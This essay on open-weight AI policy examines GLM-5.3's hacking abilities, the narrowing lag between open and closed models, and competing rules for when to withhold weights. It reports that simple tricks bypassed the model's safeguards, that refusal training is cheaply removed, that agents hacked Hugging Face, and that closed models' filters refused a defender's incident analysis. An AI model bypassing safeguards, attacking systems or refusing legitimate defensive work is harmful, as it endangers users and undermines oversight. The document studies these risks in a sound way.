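The *Recommendations* chapter of NTIA's report describes monitoring in which the government would keep, for each risk, one or more warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. In a hypothetical case, the risk might be automated hacking, the indicator might be the share of test networks that the best closed model can break into, and the threshold might be half. Once a model passed that threshold, officials would consider responses such as mandatory testing before anyone published the weights of a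 model with similar abilities.

NTIA also explains why a threshold can't be based on size alone. The executive order's definition of a powerful model required "tens of billions" of parameters, which are roughly the same as weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B has only about 8 billion, but it beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

The most useful idea in the chapter is the "policymaking runway," the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. During that time, officials can study the ability in a model that its developer can still withdraw. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Twenty-two months might be enough to run tests, consult people and write a rule, but five probably isn't, especially for a government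 that, as NTIA admitted, lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

NTIA argued that a ban in 2024 would have cut off the research needed to learn whether a ban was justified. That argument is strong when the models are fairly harmless but gets weaker as they become more capable, because NTIA also conceded that evidence of a danger might arrive only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. If the US imposed restrictions, developers in other countries could still publish similar weights.

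## 2025 and 2026: the arguments meet stronger open models

Bateman seems to have said nothing substantial about open weights under his own name since the 2024 paper. He now hosts *The World Unpacked*, the Carnegie Endowment's weekly podcast on world affairs. Open weights didn't come up in his first episode, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), an interview with Nate Soares, who wants governments to agree on a worldwide freeze on the race to build AI smarter than humans. Bateman mostly asked questions, which don't reveal his own opinions, but he said from experience that international arrangements, such as norms on cyber operations, very often get stuck on monitoring and enforcement. An agreement about published weights would presumably have the same problem, since nobody can count the copies.

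Comparing the joint paper's claims with later events is the best remaining way to test the position Bateman signed on to. He didn't make these comparisons himself and might not accept the results.

### GLM-5.3

The signatories wrote in 2024 that no major company had yet released an open model that it clearly should not have. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai introduced in August 2026, is the strongest candidate for a counterexample, though Bateman has not proposed it. Z.ai was an unlikely company to make such a mistake, because its staff had worked with Concordia AI on the framework by Tse and colleagues, which asks for extra caution with open weights.

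At first Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's benchmark results gave Z.ai good reason to be careful. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Z.ai did delay the weights, though Concordia isn't a neutral judge of that decision because it had worked with Z.ai.

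It was also short, and by mid-September anyone could download the weights. On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model was good at building complete exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break in) without human help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and that defenders can use the model too.

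Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains when people fear open ones. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The weak safeguards aren't surprising either. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those systems, which leaves only the refusal training, and people can reverse that cheaply, as Withers pointed out in 2024.

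An open model can also appeal to criminals even when a closed one is better at hacking. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an essay about GLM-5.3's predecessor, argues that attackers who use a closed model risk revealing their targets and methods to the company that hosts it. That risk seems to have kept some attackers away from the best models, and an open model removes it. If this is right, comparing only the models' hacking skill will understate the marginal risk of publishing weights.

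Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the alarm in early October. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it announced in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction, and that it seemed likely to prove false.

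A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and more reports of hacks followed, in what people called "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written at the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" understates the problem for anyone who wasn't already expecting an expensive and turbulent period. He still argued that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

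He gives an example from the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, but the model makes an important step cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page explains that Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so anyone can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

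The rise in reported hacks came soon after Z.ai published the weights, but the timing alone doesn't show that the attackers were using GLM-5.3.

The 2024 claim was fair when the signatories made it, but it's hard to repeat with confidence now. The harm traced to GLM-5.3 is still too uncertain to prove that the release did more damage than good, but the decision to release it looks bad anyway. Z.ai knew the model was unusually good at hacking and could have held the weights back longer while defenders used the hosted version to fix their software. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

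### Does each release matter less?

Bateman and colleagues also predicted that each new release might matter less as open models multiplied, which they have since done. By September 2026, the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026) was tracking 96 models and classed 51% of them as open in some way. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) includes a timeline of ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, nine of them from Chinese companies.

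The tenth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, fits the prediction well, although this is an interpretation Bateman hasn't offered himself. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared it with closed models and existing open ones. The altered version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. It added at most a little to what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI counted these results in favor of release.

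This was close to the marginal-risk assessment that the signatories had asked for. It also covered what people might do after removing the safeguards.

GLM-5.3 fits the prediction less well. The strongest open model before it was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two effectively tie on an index of intelligence benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.3 added a lot in hacking, which the index doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues start their procedure with a specific threat because a release can be unremarkable overall and still add a lot in one dangerous skill.

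The way Z.ai made the model is also worrying. It improved the model's coding and agentic abilities solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, finished on July 8, found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and well below that of the strongest closed American models. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks. Within about two months, it had turned the same weights into something much more dangerous. Another well-equipped group could in principle have done the same, since the weights were public. Testing GLM-5.2 as released couldn't have revealed this risk, which OpenAI's method was designed to look for.

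The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short, narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months before it.

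GLM-5.3 is consistent with the shorter estimate, since Z.ai introduced it in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. This is the period that NTIA called the policymaking runway, and it's very little time to study a new danger, write a rule and put it into effect.

Closed models still lead. In October they held the top eight places on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up in every area. But their lag doesn't make open models safe, because a model four months behind the best one can be dangerous if the best one was dangerous four months ago.

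### The argument between the companies

The 2024 paper described two camps that were moving closer together. Bateman hasn't said publicly whether he thinks they still are, but events in the summer of 2026 made further convergence look unlikely.

On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published his first post on X. According to Tech Policy Press, it linked to an open letter in which 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, warned Washington not to restrict open source too heavily. Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors a more cautious approach, and his company's report on GLM-5.3 provided the best evidence for it.

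An industry letter supporting open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, says America's leadership in AI will depend on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector rather than on one frontier model. It cites the history of open-source software, which lowered costs and gave American engineers and entrepreneurs a shared foundation to build on. The comparison works better here than it did in the safety debate, because free software did make it cheaper to start a company, and free models may do the same. The comparison gives no reason to think that criminals will find a published model less useful.

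Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) argues that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and kept it shallow. There is much truth in this, but an argument can be true even if a company profits from it. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, questions about the incident set off the security filters of closed models, so Hugging Face used an open model to analyze the attack. The open model helped a defender when closed ones wouldn't, as Huang would predict.

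People outside the companies were often less divided. Elizabeth Seger, who signed the 2024 paper and is now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Someone can believe that and still think Z.ai should have waited. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that the country needs both open and closed models. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argue that developers should go further than publishing weights, so neither fits neatly on one side of a debate over whether to publish them at all.

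Companies change how openly they release their models. RedMonk notes that OpenAI went from the open GPT-2 to the closed GPT-3 and back to the open gpt-oss. Meta moved from Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, which it promised to open but hadn't by early September. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter license than Kimi K2. These choices seem to reflect business decisions about particular products much more than loyalty to a principle.

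The signatories were probably right that people like themselves had come to agree on how to discuss a release, but nobody from Nvidia or Microsoft signed the paper. People who agree on how to discuss a release can also still disagree about whether to make it, and by 2026 far more money depended on that decision.

### Where the line should fall

The signatories thought the remaining task was to work out which models need special restrictions. People have since proposed ways to draw that line, but they disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Regulators would have to weigh proven risks against the benefits. *Beyond the Binary* instead proposes tiers of release, in which a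 model's degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It also finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

Applying both rules to GLM-5.3 shows how far apart they are. This is an illustration, and Bateman has endorsed neither rule.

| Proposal | If the evidence is unclear | GLM-5.3 in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* | Publish | Probably publish, since the benchmarks showed ability but nobody had yet shown harm |
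| *Beyond the Binary* | Limit access | Probably keep it hosted, since simple tricks defeated its safeguards |

Under the first rule, regulators may get their proof only after the weights are released. The second could amount to a ban on the most capable open models. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent preprint that found no current method of making open models tamper-resistant withstands every attack. If demonstrated safety means safeguards that survive tampering, no model with dangerous abilities can pass today. The tiered approach is still better for a model like GLM-5.3, because a developer can correct excessive caution later. But its supporters should admit that some models might stay in the lower tiers for years.

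Developers can also leave harmful material out of the training data, so the model has less dangerous knowledge to recover. This seems more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it.

Any line also needs a government that can enforce it, and an American ban on publishing weights wouldn't have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. America's AI Action Plan describes open models as strategically valuable, according to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, and Brookings warns that US rules penalizing open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open models are already Chinese, and thinks surprisingly little attention has gone to what Washington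 should do about them.

Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would give honest users a good alternative to Chinese models and make them less dependent on Chinese companies. It would do much less to stop attackers, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

Beijing has more direct influence than Washington over the Chinese developers that matter most here. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, find that government support has contributed substantially to the success of China's open models, and warn that this support is not guaranteed to continue. If Beijing decided that some models were too dangerous to release openly, it could limit the supply more than any U.S. rule could.

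For now, developers decide for themselves which models are too dangerous to release openly. GLM-5.3 shows how little the 2024 paper's precautions can achieve without a rule for when to withhold the weights. Z.ai staged the model's release, as the paper's signatories recommended for advanced models. It recognized the danger and tested the model, then published the weights a few weeks later.
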